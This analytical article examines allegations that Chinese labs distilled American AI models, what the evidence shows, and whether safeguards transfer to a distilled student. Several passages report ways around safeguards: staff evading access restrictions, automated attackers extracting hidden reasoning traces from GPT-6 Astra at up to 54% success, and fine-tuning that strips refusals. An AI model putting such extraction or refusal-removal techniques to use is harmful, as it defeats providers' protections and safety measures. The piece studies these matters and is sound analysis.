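Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of one campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

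OpenAI's September claims are more limited. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that the company wasn't sure whether all the operators formed a single group. OpenAI also didn't say how many users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. According to Just Security, OpenAI had told Congress in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

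Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

One of the agencies' more specific claims has inconsistent dates. They say that DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But they date R1 to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

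### Denials and counter-accusations

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusations baseless in fact and law, and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere, including American ones, use. The ministry accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private commercial interests, and threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press article in Broadband Breakfast.

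DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought then that it was too soon to say whether the company's models had been a source.

The ministry's charge of double standards rests partly on American companies' use of Chinese models. Lambert confirms in Interconnects that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. But developers can download the Chinese models and, where the licence allows it, distil them, so the comparison doesn't show that the American companies did what they accuse others of doing.

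The charge has more force where the teacher is closed. Lambert says that his own institute's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and he describes distillation through closed services as a long-standing grey area. If xAI distilled from OpenAI without permission, the practice isn't confined to China either. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development and warned that restricting it would put the US at a disadvantage, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*

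Other critics point to how the complaining companies got their own training data. *Distilling the arguments down* compares the companies' complaints to those of authors and publishers, who object that AI companies used copyrighted work without permission to build competing products. The comparison is relevant to whether the companies deserve sympathy, and perhaps to what the law should say, but not to whether the alleged copying took place.

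### What outsiders can't check

The evidence for these claims is in the American companies' account records and server logs and in the Chinese companies' training data. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published such records for the most recent allegations, which concern GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026. Those allegations rely largely on anonymous sources. Server logs alone would not prove distillation, because they can show that someone collected answers but not that the answers were used to train a particular model.

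According to The Indian Express, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organizations tested several open-weight models as possible students. They asked each model 90 questions and supplied the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. Kimi K3 in particular continued in a way that closely resembled the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, nor a DeepSeek model resembled Claude as closely.

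The comparison models make it less likely that the resemblance arises only because all reasoning models sound alike. But the researchers accept that their results can't establish distillation as the cause. Kimi K3 might have acquired the resemblance from purchased transcripts, public text or another distilled model. The DeepSeek result doesn't refute Anthropic's accusation, since a company can use a teacher model to grade answers or write programming tasks without the student model learning how the teacher reasons.

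### What hidden reasoning adds

A reasoning trace can contain steps that the final answer leaves out, so providers have tried especially hard to protect it. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, the company describes an internal experiment on how much the exact trace adds to a student's skill in cybersecurity. Two students started from the same pretrained model, and their training data came from a teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. They differed in what they saw:

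| Student | Training material |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools |
| Exact traces | The teacher's complete reasoning |

After supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. Its advantage became much smaller after the researchers trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that this student was then ahead only with the most computation tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says less precisely that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets", meaning when the models could do more computing while answering.

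This may be because the complete traces taught the student to reason at greater length, which helps only if the student has room to finish. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. That is reasonable for an attacker with plenty of computing power. For others, the baseline student's success suggests that much of the useful information was already in what ordinary users can see. Javaheri and colleagues likewise found that summaries can work about as well as full reasoning if reinforcement learning follows.

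The comparison measures what exact traces add to distillation, not what distillation adds to a model trained without a teacher. The two students also learned from harmless work. OpenAI is concerned that a student can learn from such work how to find software vulnerabilities, then use that skill to attack.

OpenAI also tested how well its newer safeguards protect the traces. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones:

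| Reasoning that the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At the rates for earlier prompts, 16,000 attempts would recover about 8,640 traces from the older system and 32 from the newer one. These figures only illustrate the size of the change, because real attackers may be better or worse than the six models OpenAI used in its test. The test was also internal and measured only whether hidden reasoning leaked. A student model could still learn from the visible answers.

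### How much copying explains

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), gave an early reason to doubt that training on a model's answers reproduces its abilities. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often judged the fine-tuned models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. But on targeted tests, these models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. The raters hadn't noticed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge.

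That result concerned small models, short answers and a modest amount of data. Later students learned from long reasoning traces and improved on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student of R1 far outperformed the same base model trained directly by reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, since mathematics was well represented in R1's training examples. They suggest that copying works best for skills the student asks about extensively, especially when its base model is already strong.

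The disputed campaigns probably collected far more data than Gudibande and colleagues used. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February amount to 150–400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even if this total is divided among the three companies, it is orders of magnitude more than the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, which the research institute Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. If the total were divided equally, each company would have 50–133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 figure.

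But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each company's exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek collected about 1.4–3.6 billion tokens, less than the estimate for R1's fine-tuning data, and MiniMax collected 118–314 billion. The February figures are therefore much stronger evidence that distillation was important to MiniMax than that it was important to DeepSeek. However, they include only what Anthropic detected, and Anthropic's later figures for DeepSeek are far higher.

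CNAS also argues that these companies wouldn't spend so much on copying if it didn't work. It adds that some Chinese researchers have spoken of a reliance on shortcuts, and that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert training data. The spending is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the traffic would make commercial sense even if no model were trained on Claude's answers. A company can relay its customers' requests to Claude to give them better answers immediately, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software development.

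To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. As CNAS acknowledges, outsiders have neither the base models nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or, equally, that they concentrated on the skills that earn the most money.

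A smaller experiment shows why the comparison with an untaught model matters. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, improved a model's financial reasoning by training it on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A model distilled from its own outputs reached the same score, so someone who had tested only DeepSeek's student would have wrongly credited the teacher with the whole improvement. The study comes from a company that promotes the resulting model, and its result may not extend to harder skills that a student can't yet practise alone.

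Some political claims go further than this evidence. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said Chinese developers can "never get ahead" because they distil American models. Students can outperform their teachers, particularly after reinforcement learning, so copying early in a model's development doesn't limit it to its teacher's performance. Only a company that did nothing but copy would have to wait for each new teacher.

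Stronger defences could provide better evidence of how much copying from Claude matters. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early results show its new safeguards cutting the data distillers collect by about 90–99%. If the affected companies' next models improved just as quickly, copying from Claude might have mattered less than Anthropic believes. However, the anonymous sources in the same report say the companies turned to OpenAI instead. Before drawing any conclusion, an outsider would have to know that the companies hadn't found another teacher model.

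### Whether safeguards carry over

The American companies argue that a distilled model is dangerous because it acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says such models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum says that models distilled for programming learn little, if any, of their teachers' safety training, but neither presents a test of the claim.

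Many safeguards are separate from the model, so a student can't learn them from the teacher's answers. For example, a provider may block dangerous requests with separate classifiers, check customers' identities or close suspicious accounts.

The teacher's own refusals are different because they are answers, so a student trained on many refusals of dangerous requests can learn to refuse too. Similarly, Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that students trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text than the base models they started from. But a learner who wants programming skill will mostly collect working programs and has good reason to delete refusals, which don't teach programming. Fine-tuning on reasoning problems can also weaken a student's existing tendency to refuse, even when the problems are harmless.

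Yu and colleagues tested whether political censorship, a related kind of trained restriction, transfers from teacher to student. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, showed more censorship on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions, by about 45 points across 76 pairs. Students trained on its answers to financial questions improved at financial reasoning but showed no more censorship than the original American base model. This supports the view that an ability can transfer without the restrictions that accompany it in the teacher. However, the experiment did not test refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the teacher and students came from different model families, between which subliminal learning is usually weak or absent.

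A student model can have safeguards that its training data lacked, because its developer can add refusals and classifiers, just as a developer who used no teacher would have to. In one example of a company deliberately shaping its model's restrictions, Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. The safety of a distilled model therefore depends largely on which safeguards its developer adds and, if the developer publishes the parameters, on whether later users remove them.
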